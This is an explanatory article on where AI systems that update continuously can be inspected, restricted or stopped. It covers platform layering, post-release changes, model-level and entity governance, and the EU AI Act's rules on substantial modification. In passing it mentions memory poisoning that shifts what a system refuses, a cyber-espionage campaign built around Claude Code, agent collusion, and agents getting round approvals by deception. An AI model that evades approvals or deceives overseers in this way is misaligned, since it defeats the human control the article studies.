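# Control points for governing AI systems that update continuously

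## What control points are and how AI services change

In AI governance, a control point is a place in the making or delivery of an AI system where an identifiable party can inspect, restrict, change or stop it. A pharmacy counter is a similar point for medicines, where the pharmacist can read a prescription, query it or refuse to fill it. Many AI rules are based on the assumption that such a point exists and that a known company is responsible for it.

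A chokepoint is a control point that most or all routes to a system must pass through, like the only road bridge to an island. A kill switch is a maintained ability to stop a system running or end all access to it. An escalator's emergency stop button is a kill switch as long as someone keeps it wired up and tested. An access control is a rule about who may use a system and for what, together with the mechanism that enforces it. For example, a hotel key card opens one guest's room until checkout, but not the kitchen. Having one of these does not give you the others. A card reader on the front door is a control point, but it is not a chokepoint if people can also enter through an open fire door.

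A modern AI service is built around a model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A checkpoint is one saved, fixed state of the weights. Users interact with an AI system, which combines the model with instructions, filters, memory, tools and software.

Much AI regulation focuses on controlling the model's developer, largely for economic reasons. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces this focus to the cost of training frontier models, the most capable of their day. Only a small number of companies can afford to train them, so most safety work came to be done there. These companies test a model for dangerous abilities before release, then guard its weights or train it to refuse certain requests. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google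 DeepMind, call this model-level governance, meaning rules and safeguards based on what a particular model can do. It works best when the system tested is also the system in use. In commercial AI the two differ, because the model reaches its users through a chain of companies and at least one of them is usually changing something.

### One question, seven layers

Suppose a tenant opens LeaseLens, an invented legal-assistant app, and asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit.

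Before sending the tenant's question to the model, the app maker's software adds a system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every request), passages of tenancy law from its own document store, and notes from the tenant's earlier chats. The maker can rewrite any of this overnight, or close the app. If it closes the app, the tenant loses LeaseLens, but the same model still answers the same question through rival apps.

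LeaseLens is a small firm, so it buys access from a reseller that holds accounts with several AI developers. The reseller runs a model router, software that picks a model for each request according to price, difficulty or availability. If the reseller cuts LeaseLens off, LeaseLens looks for another reseller. If the reseller drops a model, the router sends the tenant's question to a different developer's model, and the tenant may not notice.

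The next control point is the cloud platform, which can suspend the reseller's account or remove a model from its catalogue. Either step closes only one route to the model. *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic's documentation page for its Claude models, lists the same model under one name on Anthropic's own interface, a matching name on Google Cloud, and a name with the prefix `anthropic.` on Amazon Bedrock. *Available models*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a separate service called Claude Platform on AWS, which offers the same models as Anthropic's interface under identical names. Withdrawing a Claude model from Bedrock would leave it available through Anthropic's interface, Google Cloud and Claude Platform on AWS.

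Other companies' software sends requests to a model through the developer's interface, or API, where the developer can refuse a customer or retire a model. But a developer may offer access to the same model in more than one way. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company retired GPT-4o from its ChatGPT app on February 13, 2026, but made no change to the API at that time, so software that called the model directly could keep using it. Cloud companies can also provide access. Anthropic's documentation refers to models that AWS serves and to a "Google managed" offering, so a request can reach a Claude model without going through Anthropic's own API. Closing a developer's API therefore may not stop a copy that a cloud company runs. To stop that copy, the developer would have to rely on its contract or on some technical control over the copy.

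A safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks some requests or answers, checks the question before it reaches the model and often checks the answer before it is sent. Whoever runs that copy of the service can make the classifier stricter or looser, and a careless adjustment could start blocking harmless questions about evictions. The adjustment does not affect copies of the model that run with a different classifier or without one.

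The model's weights are the next control point. If the developer controls every copy, deleting or replacing the weights changes what every customer of that model receives. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so downloaded copies keep working even after the developer deletes or replaces its own.

The lowest layer is the chips, which sit in a data centre whose operator can cut the power. Doing so stops everything running in the building but may not stop the service, because cloud companies spread requests over many sites. AWS serves some Claude models this way through what it calls cross-region inference, which customers select by putting a prefix such as `us.` or `global.` before the model's name.

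This arrangement, in which one model reaches users through a chain of companies, is called platform layering. Every layer is a control point for something. If a developer has kept every copy of a model, the weights are close to a chokepoint for that model. But the tenant wanted legal advice from an AI, and nothing in the chain is a chokepoint for that.

### What can change after release

Continuous updating means frequent change to any part of an AI system after release, whether or not the weights change. An inspector who examines only the weights will miss most of the changes described below. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 ways of altering a trained model. Two of its criteria are useful here: what the change affects and how long it lasts.

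The most thorough way to change an AI service is to replace the model's weights. The developer trains the model further, saves a new checkpoint and puts it into service, sometimes with unexpected results. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. The company had meant only to improve the length of the answers. Returning a service to an earlier version, as OpenAI did, is called a rollback, and it requires that someone has kept the earlier checkpoint and the means to serve it.

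Changing a model's instructions can alter its behaviour for every user at once, even though its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, documents a case. Ahead of a new model, engineers added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, telling the model to keep its answers short. The company had found no harm in weeks of internal testing. After users complained, a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for two different models, and the company removed the line four days after shipping it. Afdideh and colleagues call this kind of system prompt "version-persistent" because the text stays in place until somebody edits it, and they treat each edit as a change to the system. Changing a setting can also alter behaviour without changing the weights. For example, the operator sets how long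 a model reasons before it answers, and a lower setting can make the same model noticeably worse.

A new classifier or router changes which requests get through or which model receives them. In autumn 2025, OpenAI was using a router in ChatGPT to send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. On October 3, it announced that an updated GPT-5 Instant handled these conversations just as well and that the router would send them there instead. A person in distress would then get an answer from a different model, possibly not the one they had selected, although ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Output filters also plainly belong among the control points for a service. Afdideh and colleagues leave them out of their scheme because filters do not modify the model, but note that regulators may still care about them.

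Accumulated memory is harder to see because it changes without anyone releasing an update. A chatbot that seems to know its user is typically looking up stored information. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Claude stores chat information in a separate database and consults it much as it would an attached file. The contents grow with use. *Context Scaling* (2026) describes how a poisoned summary or memory can spread errors from one session to the next, and how repeated updates of this sort can shift what a system refuses to do after its checkpoint has passed a safety evaluation. It proposes keeping versions of memories as well as models, and making the rollback of each separately auditable. That seems right, because restoring last month's checkpoint would leave a bad note in the database, where the restored model would read it like any other.

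New tools extend what a model can do without making it more intelligent. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's developer documentation for that model, lists web search, a computer-use tool and a hosted shell for running commands. LeaseLens would pose different risks if it could file a court form rather than only write paragraphs. Goemans and colleagues note that most additions of this kind matter little for catastrophic risk, but they give Big Sleep as a counterexample. This Google DeepMind system joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability.

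These changes also differ in how easily they can be undone. If a system retrieves a harmful document, its operator can delete the document. If the model has been trained on the same material, the operator would have to alter the weights selectively, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* warns that nobody knows how to do that reliably. The operator can go back to an older checkpoint, but the model then loses everything useful it has learned since.

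### How fast the changes come

AI services change most slowly through discrete releases, when a company launches a new model with a new name, an announcement and usually some published safety testing. Even at this pace, changes can be frequent. Between March 3 and March 18, 2026, OpenAI listed five changes to the models in ChatGPT. It released a new version of its everyday model and, two days later, a new reasoning model. It withdrew the GPT-5.1 family. It also adjusted the everyday model's tone, partly to stop it from ending answers with teasers, and then added a smaller model as a fallback for people who had used up their allowance.

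Alongside their releases, companies make smaller changes that users often learn about late and that the company may not have intended. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 on two settings. The same update mistakenly shortened it on a third and longest setting, Extended, which the company restored on February 4. For those 25 days, customers who had chosen Extended got less thinking time than before, though the model's name had not changed.

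The Claude Code episode shows how confusing this gets when changes overlap. Besides adding the line about short answers, Anthropic had lowered the tool's default reasoning effort on March 4 and, on March 26, introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for over an hour. Each change affected a different share of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems, and the bug alone took more than a week to track down. Software that called the same models through the API was unaffected, so two customers could have used identical weights and truthfully reported different experiences. Anthropic had this much trouble even with full access to its own code, so an outside inspector would probably struggle too.

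Continual learning is the third pace, though it is strictly a different process, in which the model's weights change in response to data it processes in use. Some commercial systems have worked this way for years; *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) gives algorithmic trading platforms and fraud detection as examples. Large language models mostly have not, because of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned earlier. Continual learning could overwrite safety training in this way, and hostile users could deliberately feed the model bad examples. Goemans and colleagues identify both dangers, and experiments have begun to test how real they are.

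### Frozen weights in late 2026

Developers say, with some qualifications, that deployed frontier models still have fixed weights between releases. Anthropic's position is the firmest. In documentation that already covers the November 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, it commits not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. A changed model gets a new ID. However, Anthropic reserves the right to change the components around the weights, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the procedure that picks each next word from the model's predictions), and says these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

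A model ID is a version identifier, which is a name, number or file fingerprint meant to identify exactly which version is running. Customers can't tell from a name alone whether it always refers to the same version. `claude-sonnet-4-6` is one fixed model, but `claude-sonnet-4-5`, on Anthropic's API, is an alias that points to the most recent dated version. OpenAI also has aliases. According to its *Changelog* for July 2026, requests for `gpt-5.6` go to `gpt-5.6-sol`. OpenAI also offers snapshots that "lock in a specific version of the model", but the list of snapshots and aliases for GPT-6 Astra contained only one name, which was undated.

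Model names are even less precise inside ChatGPT. In February, March and May 2026, OpenAI changed the style of the then-current Instant model without changing its name. The February and May changes also applied to the API. In the entries announcing these changes, OpenAI did not disclose whether it had changed the weights or the instructions. Either way, the weights can stay fixed between updates while one name covers several successive versions.

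The main commercial exception is a specialised model, Composer, which the programming-tool company Cursor retrains on its users' interactions. Cursor describes producing "a new checkpoint every five hours", which is continual learning in batches. Each checkpoint does not change once saved, so an inspector could examine it, but at that rate the live service would be more than thirty checkpoints ahead by the end of a week-long inspection.

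### Four questions to ask of a control point

A control point acts on a particular object, such as a customer's account, a model's name, a line of instructions, a file of weights or a rack of chips. Choosing the wrong object can make an intervention useless. Replacing the weights would not have repaired Claude Code in April 2026, because the faults came from a setting, a bug and a sentence in its instructions.

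**Who can operate a control point?** Knowledge of a problem, legal authority to order a change and the technical means to make it often belong to three different parties. LeaseLens receives the tenant's complaint but cannot change the classifier. The developer can change it but, if LeaseLens buys through a reseller, may not know that LeaseLens exists. A court has the authority to order a change, but only from a party able to make it.

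An order that blocks a model by name can miss other routes to the same model. Blocking `anthropic.claude-opus-4-7` would cover the model's name on Bedrock but not `claude-opus-4-7`, its name elsewhere. Even if the order blocked both names, a reseller's router could substitute another model. That would defeat an order meant to stop a particular use, but not one meant only to stop that model.

A control point may not hold after an AI service is updated. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Pro. A restriction that named GPT-5.1 would have stopped applying to those conversations that day.

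## Theoretical arguments for and against relying on control points

### Origins in internet law

By 2003, a Pennsylvania law let the state's attorney general obtain court orders requiring internet service providers to block Pennsylvanians' access to illegal pornography. The publishers might live anywhere, but Pennsylvania courts could reach a provider with customers in the state. In *Internet Points of Control*, Zittrain (2003) used this law to ask where between a publisher and a reader a government can usefully intervene.

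Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, divides the path data takes to a reader into five phases: the source of the data, the source's internet provider, the middle of the network where large carriers exchange traffic, the reader's provider, and the reader's own computer. He argues that the choice of phase strongly affects how well a control works, as engineering and as policy. A government needs a party that is legally responsible and within practical reach, but often no single party is both.

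Publishers usually bear the clearest responsibility, and publishing companies do respond to legal duties. US law requires pornography businesses to keep records of performers' ages and to advertise that they comply. A Google search for the law's citation in December 2002 returned about 113,000 results, most of them apparently statements of compliance. Individual publishers are harder to reach because they may be anonymous or abroad, or may not expect anyone to pursue them. Their internet providers are easier to find, but US law shielded providers from most claims for damages over what their customers sent. Material that a mainstream provider drops can also reappear on an obscure one, "still only a click away" for most readers.

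A control at the source can also restrict too much. The Communications Decency Act made it a crime to send indecent material to minors, and the Supreme Court struck down that provision because cautious publishers would have withheld lawful material from adults. Zittrain nonetheless expected control to replace the internet's early anarchy. He thought Pennsylvania's scheme was unwieldy and open to constitutional challenge, but that a few changes to the network could make it comprehensive.

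*Control point analysis* (Clark, 2012) offers a more general way to look for control points. Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, observes that governments mostly shape the internet indirectly. They pass laws, buy equipment, fund research and join standards bodies, all of which influence others who can change what the network does. Clark therefore asks who has direct control, what options they have, and how others can influence them.

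*The Final Report* of a joint MIT and Harvard project (Choucri, 2015) describes a procedure for finding control points. An analyst picks something a user wants to do, such as retrieving a web page, and traces every step. At each step the analyst lists who can act, what they can do, where they can do it, and what would happen if they did it. To open a page, for example, a browser looks up the site's numerical address, an internet provider carries the request, and the site's server replies. Whoever runs the look-up service can return a false address, the provider can drop the traffic, and the site's host can delete the page. The project compared the United States, China and Google and found different mechanisms of control in each.

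The procedure can also be applied to systems without a central operator. *Who controls anonymity?* (Rady, 2012) applied it to Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom by passing traffic through a series of relays. The paper listed the possible control actions and then inferred which political actors could carry out each one. For the tenant who asks LeaseLens about a deposit, the list of actors would start before the app maker, with the app store that distributes the app and the phone company that carries the request. Both could cut off the tenant's access but could not correct bad legal advice.

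Being able to intervene also does not guarantee the intended result. *Who controls cyberspace?* (Choucri and Clark, 2013) gives several examples. When WikiLeaks released classified US documents in 2010, the US government tried to suppress them, but they quickly moved to servers overseas. Pakistan's government blocked YouTube over an anti-Islamic film trailer and temporarily disrupted the site around the world. Egypt's government turned off the internet early in the country's revolution, but this did little to alter the revolt. China was more successful in blocking searches for "Egypt" and "Arab Spring". The Egyptian case seems the most relevant to AI kill switches, because the switch worked but did not achieve what the government wanted.

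Even an accurate list of control points goes out of date. In a later book, Choucri and Clark found that the internet was evolving much faster than the tools for regulating it. The list may also leave out a good deal of influence. *Beyond "Points of Control"* (Badouard, Mabi and Sire, 2016) points out that companies often steer people without blocking anything. Google, for instance, uses guidelines and a ranking system to influence how people build websites. Similarly, an AI developer that cuts the price of one model may move thousands of requests to it, because resellers' routers choose partly by price.

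Some people want fewer control points. Benkler (2017), writing about the internet, treats them as concentrations of power and urges people to keep identifying new ones and building ways around them. In AI, too, any control point that a careful regulator can use will also be available to later regulators, who may be less careful. Governments that want dependable control points must therefore decide who may operate them as well as where to put them.

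### Why regulators chose the model

Most AI regulators who have looked for a control point have chosen the model and its developer. This choice is attractive in Zittrain's terms because the few companies that can afford to train frontier models are large, well known and easy to sue. They are also the only ones who can act before anyone else has a copy of the model.

Model-level governance also assumes, according to Goemans and colleagues, that a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing power and data used to train it. Researchers have found regular mathematical relationships, called scaling laws, between the computing power used in training and a model's performance. If those relationships account for most of what a model can do, a developer can estimate in advance which models will need careful testing. It can then test each one once, before release, and apply the findings to every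 product built on it. For example, if a model refuses to forge court orders, every legal app that uses it would inherit that refusal.

Model-level governance does well on some of the four questions for judging a control point. It acts on a definite object, the weights, and a known company can change them. A new checkpoint can trigger a new round of tests. Model-level governance does worse on alternative routes, because a user who can't get something from one model may get it from another. It is also of little use when an update doesn't change the weights, and many updates don't.

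Goemans and colleagues identify three ways this approach can fail. In an elicitation failure, the developer does not discover what people will be able to do with the model after release. In a mitigation failure, the developer knows about a dangerous ability but cannot adequately suppress it. The third problem, overhang cost, is that missing an ability becomes more harmful over time. Risk can grow even if a developer's tests miss the same share of abilities each year, because the missed abilities may become more dangerous.

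### Improvements that come from outside the model

The paper focuses on elicitation failure, which it attributes to "non-model gains", improvements in ability that come from neither the initial training nor the developer's standard refinements afterwards. Goemans and colleagues sort these gains into three kinds.

Inference gain comes from using more computing power while the model is answering. For example, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini through recursive self-aggregation, in which the model repeatedly combines its draft answers into new ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, which was generally the better model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Results like these weaken the case for guarding only the best models, because someone who can't get past the safeguards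 on a leading model may be able to download a weaker one and run it for longer.

Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, elaborate instructions, or software that divides a task among several copies. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system of this kind around Claude Code for a cyber-espionage campaign. Such systems can be cheap compared with training a model, and once someone publishes the method, anyone can copy it. A developer is unlikely to anticipate all of them. But Anthropic was able to disrupt the campaign, so the case is not purely a failure of control at the developer. Testing a model before release and monitoring how customers use it are separate controls, even when the same company operates both.

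Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer does not have, such as a government's secret list of software vulnerabilities. The size of this effect is hard to know because outsiders can't test the combination. Goemans and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and others, which found that specialised data could improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. That figure concerns specialised data in general, so it is weak evidence about state secrets. Few actors hold such assets, so this is a problem for national security agencies more than for ordinary regulation.

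According to the paper, robots, continual learning, and the combined effects of many interacting AI systems are likely to cause further problems. For instance, a minor flaw in one widely used model could appear in thousands of organisations at once.

One objection is that the underlying model still limits what these additions can achieve. Big Sleep and other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, and the same software wrapped around a much weaker model might have found nothing. Goemans and colleagues accept this but reply that additions let more people reach a dangerous level of ability, even if the highest level stays the same. Both points can be true. A government worried about the most capable system should still watch the companies that train frontier models. If it is worried about how many criminal groups can break into a hospital's computers, it also has to think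 about cheaper models and freely shared software, which those companies have much less control over.

### Spreading control across the chain

Goemans and colleagues want to keep model-level governance but change how developers test. A developer would assess what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than try to find everything it could ever do. After release, the developer would watch public leaderboards and code repositories for new techniques and retest the model when they appeared.

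They also propose system governance, which would place some responsibility on companies whose products make a model substantially more capable, such as a general-purpose agent that far outperforms its base model. Most legal assistants would not qualify, so LeaseLens would probably have no new duties. This seems sensible, but someone has to work out which few of many thousands of products qualify, and a product can start to qualify overnight when its maker adds a tool.

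Agent governance would limit what AI agents may do without supervision, give them identifiers so that people can trace their actions, and set rules for how they communicate with one another. It is partly a response to failures that involve several agents, such as collusion, which testing a model in isolation can't reveal. Under cloud governance, the companies that supply computing power would help look for signs of misuse. Entity governance would regulate the organisations that develop and deploy AI.

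Critics could reasonably say that much of this is premature. System governance must cover a huge number of dissimilar companies, and cloud monitoring faces legal, technical and commercial obstacles. Having many schemes that only partly work could also spread regulators' attention too thin. Goemans and colleagues argue only that it would be imprudent to wait for model-level governance to fail before developing alternatives, not that every proposal is ready to use. That is a good argument for research and small trials, but not yet for any particular rule.

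### Regulating the organisation

Entity governance shifts attention from individual AI models and systems to the organisations behind them. For this idea, Goemans and colleagues cite *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Ball and Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In their account, a company's incentives, culture and decision-making strongly affect how it handles risk. Regulators could therefore require reporting channels, safety committees and clear lines of accountability, or go further and make certain companies register or obtain authorisation.

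The main attraction of relying on control points is that a company changes more slowly than its products. Cursor may go through several checkpoints of Composer in a day, but it remains the same company. A rule requiring review of any change that lets the model reason for longer still applies after the model's name, weights and instructions have all changed. In Clark's terms, the regulator influences someone who can act on the AI system instead of acting on it directly.

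This arrangement works less well when nobody is in that position. If a developer releases a model's weights and thousands of people download them, regulating the developer will not change what those people do with their copies. Decentralised development and long supply chains cause similar problems. Suppose the reseller's router sends LeaseLens's requests to a cheaper model that misreads the app's standing instructions. The developer, the reseller and the app maker may all have excellent safety committees, yet none may have tested that combination. Goemans and colleagues also warn that licensing could protect established companies from competition, and that organisational rules can turn into paperwork.

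Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, rejects relying on AI companies in this way. Sawaf argues that a company overseeing its own system is not really governing it, just as a football team officiating its own match is not really refereeing. Outside regulators, in Sawaf's view, have the same problem because they depend on the company for information and access. Sawaf cites as an example the 2023 open letter that asked AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, which none of them did.

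The letter is a poor test of regulation because it was only a request. Sawaf's examples of effective oversight include bank supervision and the approval of medicines, where outside authorities can see into the process they regulate. A supervised bank has to cooperate, so oversight that depends on a company's cooperation can still work if the law can compel it.

Sawaf would go further and connect an independent "judgment layer" to each AI system while it runs. Outside authorities could see what the system was doing, and others could inspect the layer's decisions. This would address the conflict of interest, but somebody would still have to connect the layer, keep it connected through every update, and ensure that no requests bypassed it. The provider would probably do this for a commercial service, but there might be nobody to ask in the case of a privately downloaded model.

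### Regulating what a system may do

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues for a different approach, which is to worry less about what an AI system is and more about what it has access to. The paper defines control as the set of actions a system can carry out, given its permissions, tools, physical access and institutional approvals. A brilliant system has almost no effect on the world if it can't act or communicate, while a mediocre one could do enormous damage if it has authority over a power grid.

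Luuk therefore recommends restricting permissions before trying to restrict intelligence. Developers would keep models in an advisory role by default and require explicit approval for actions. Operators of critical infrastructure would divide authority among several people, so that deceiving or bribing one of them would not be enough. They would also require approval through a physical device for the most important actions.

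Suppose LeaseLens acquires a tool for filing court forms, and the court accepts a form only after the tenant confirms it with an identity card. The court does not need to know which model drafted the form, so its check works the same way after a new checkpoint, a change of router or a poisoned memory. The check also covers forms that people drafted with downloaded open-weight models. No control inside the AI supply chain can cover all these cases.

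However, the check cannot prevent harm that occurs without a filing. If LeaseLens wrongly tells the tenant that the landlord may keep the deposit, the tenant will probably never reach the court's website. Similarly, if a model explains how to make a weapon, a person may act on the instructions somewhere that has no check. Luuk proposes restricting knowledge as well as action, partly by removing dangerous material from training data. But that is a control on the model, so the developer has to operate it, and a later update or a connection to a search engine can undo it.

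Luuk supports the argument for approvals with a simulation of agents that improve their abilities by testing hypotheses. A number, β, represents an agent's intelligence. With probability β the agent picks the most productive hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses is productive, its chance of making a productive choice is:

β + (1 − β)r

If one agent has β = 0.9, another has β = 0.1, and a tenth of the hypotheses are productive, their chances are 0.91 and 0.19, so the first agent does about 4.8 times as well. Its advantage grows as productive hypotheses become rarer, but it can never exceed a factor of nine (0.9 divided by 0.1).

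Luuk then added chokepoints, steps that take longer because they need authorisation. In a digital setting, they cut the more intelligent agent's speed advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Luuk concludes that chokepoints slow highly intelligent agents disproportionately because those agents lose so little time elsewhere.

Much of this is simple arithmetic. If one agent needs 90 hours for a task and another needs 10, the second is nine times as fast. If both must also wait 30 hours for signatures, the totals become 120 and 40 hours, so the second is only three times as fast, though both still finish. In the simulation, an approval only adds time, and no agent can forge one or talk an official into granting it. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation is not an empirical model of deployed AI systems. It shows how a mandatory delay would change the agents' relative speeds,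 but not whether real institutions can enforce the delay.

The simulation also gives only limited support to the claim that permissions matter more than intelligence, because reducing an agent's intelligence slowed it in every scenario. Luuk replies that developers have strong reasons not to make their models less capable, and that if an AI system were improving itself very quickly, nobody could reduce its intelligence in time. But Luuk recognises that commercial pressure also works against restricting permissions. Customers buy agents to get things done, and every approval slows an agent down. Someone who has to approve hundreds of actions a day may also stop reading them.

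The hardest cases for Luuk's approach are entirely digital. For example, an agent with the right credentials could transfer money or reconfigure a company's cloud servers before anyone noticed. The proposed remedy is to "put physics in the loop", such as by requiring a second person with a physical key. This would create a chokepoint if there were no other way in.

### A stable object or a responsible party

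These proposals differ over what has to stay the same while an AI system changes. Model-level governance relies on fixed weights, entity governance on a lasting company, and Luuk's approach on a fixed boundary around what the system may do.

For many purposes, it is enough to hold a company responsible. A law could require the maker of LeaseLens to record complaints, report serious incidents and keep earlier versions for a rollback, regardless of which model was running. Similarly, a restaurant owner remains responsible for the kitchen even if the menu changes every day. But an inspector who wants to know whether the chicken is safe has to test a specific sample, and checking whether an AI system is safe likewise requires testing a specific version.

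A safety test's result applies to the version that was tested. To argue that it also applies to the next version, a company needs to know what has changed, and an outsider checking the argument needs to be able to identify both versions. The company can keep updating the live service as long as it reliably records which version was running and when.

An open-weight model presents the opposite problem. A downloaded copy of the weights can stay the same for years, and anyone with enough computing power can test it as often as they like. But if a test reveals something dangerous, nobody can recall every copy. Governance that depends on testing needs both a stable object to test and a responsible party who can act on the results. The object only has to remain stable for as long as the test result is supposed to count.

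How much these arguments matter in practice depends on quantities that have to be measured. For example, researchers could investigate the dispute over non-model gains by running the same software around several models, then several kinds of software around one model, and comparing how much each change improved performance. Goemans and colleagues call for better measurement of these effects. If the choice of model accounted for nearly all the difference in dangerous abilities, the case for moving attention away from developers would be much weaker.

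Approval systems need testing as well. Some people argue that every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw through which a superintelligent agent could gain authority over it. Luuk concedes that if this is true, controls on action are ultimately futile, but thinks the question has to be asked of each system separately. Luuk also calls for trials on real AI agents. Those trials would need to record how often an agent got around an approval or obtained one by deception, and how long it had to wait for approval.

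## Legal definitions: when an updated system counts as a new one

A law that requires a safety assessment before release also needs a rule for what happens when the system changes. Companies would put off fixing bugs if every change required a new assessment, but without any reassessment, a company could have one version assessed and then sell another. The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is roughly an unplanned change after release that affects compliance or alters what the system is for.

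The line between an updated system and a new one matters most for high-risk AI systems, which carry the Act's heaviest duties. These include AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Before releasing a high-risk system, its provider (usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name) must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

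### How the EU tests a change

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) examines the legal definition in Article 3(23) and the cases it leaves open. The paper is part of a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in how strictly regulators read the article.

A change must meet three conditions to count as a substantial modification. It must come after the system has gone on the market or into use. It must be "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". And it must either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The modified system is then legally new and needs a new conformity assessment. The law's text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page applies this rule even if the system stays with the organisation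 that already uses it. The provider doesn't have to start from scratch, since the AI Act borrows the concept from general EU product law, where manufacturers need not repeat tests on anything the change did not affect.

Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, uses it to choose staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Unless the first assessment anticipated all these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification, because the system now has a new purpose, new data and new functions.

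Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, not just the entry-level ones. It might retrain the model on the past year's applications and find that accuracy has shifted slightly between demographic groups. It might lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page, which would change who gets an interview without altering the code or the training data. Or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. AI companies make this last kind of change most readily, and its legal status depends largely on what the vendor wrote in the first assessment.

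The Act's wording is not quite consistent about when a change makes a system count as new. Recital 128, reproduced on a European Commission page, is an explanatory note that guides interpretation but is not itself a rule. Under it, a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system, is enough. In Schnurr's account, Article 3(23) requires that the change actually affect compliance. A cautious provider would reassess its system more often under the recital's wording.

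### Planning a change in advance

The exception for planned changes gives providers considerable freedom to update their systems. Under Article 43, if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. A hiring tool that adjusts its rankings after every round of interviews could therefore keep its approval, as long as it stayed within the limits that the provider had assessed.

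Providers thus have what Schnurr calls a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. A broader assessment is harder to complete and should require more evidence, but it will cover more of the later updates. The plan should also be specific enough to test. An assessor can test a promise that accuracy will not fall by more than two percentage points for any age group, but not a statement like "We may improve the model from time to time."

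Even a well-planned update can cause problems in somebody else's system. Schnurr describes a hospital where system A estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and system C uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward after surgery. A's provider recalibrates it on more recent patients, under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But C's makers tested it with the old scores, so C may now miss patients who are getting worse, even though nobody has changed it. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification, and the Act has no obvious way to treat the combination as a system that has changed.

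The same could happen to LeaseLens, the invented legal app, whose answers depend on components that several other companies update separately.

### Who does the new assessment

For seven of the eight areas on the Act's list of sensitive uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment of a modified system itself, without an outside body. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, sometimes need an outside assessor, and regulated products follow the procedures of their own sectors. So in most of the sensitive areas, the same company decides whether its change is substantial and, if so, whether the changed system passes. Public authorities can intervene later, but only if they learn of the change.

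The duty can also move from one company to another. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original provider stops being responsible for that system. The same happens to anyone who turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. LeaseLens is probably not high-risk as an advice app for tenants, but the Act's high-risk list includes AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret the law. A court that repurposed LeaseLens to help its judges decide deposit disputes would therefore become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it changed none of the code.

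The court would then need information that only LeaseLens has. The 2026 amendment to the Act requires an original provider to share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. However, LeaseLens would owe none of this if it had clearly specified that its app was not to be changed into a high-risk system. Lawyers have an obvious reason to put such a statement into every contract, since it protects a small company from obligations it never expected. But it can also leave the new provider responsible for a system it cannot examine.

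Between assessments, the Act relies on post-market monitoring, in which the provider keeps collecting and analysing information about how the system performs in use. This is the main way to discover that a learning system has gone outside its planned limits. It works only if the provider measures the right things. For example, a hiring tool's overall accuracy could stay constant while its accuracy for older applicants fell.

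### When the rules apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The amendment (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also replaced the planned compulsory monitoring template with a voluntary one, which the Commission must publish with guidance by September 2, 2027. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

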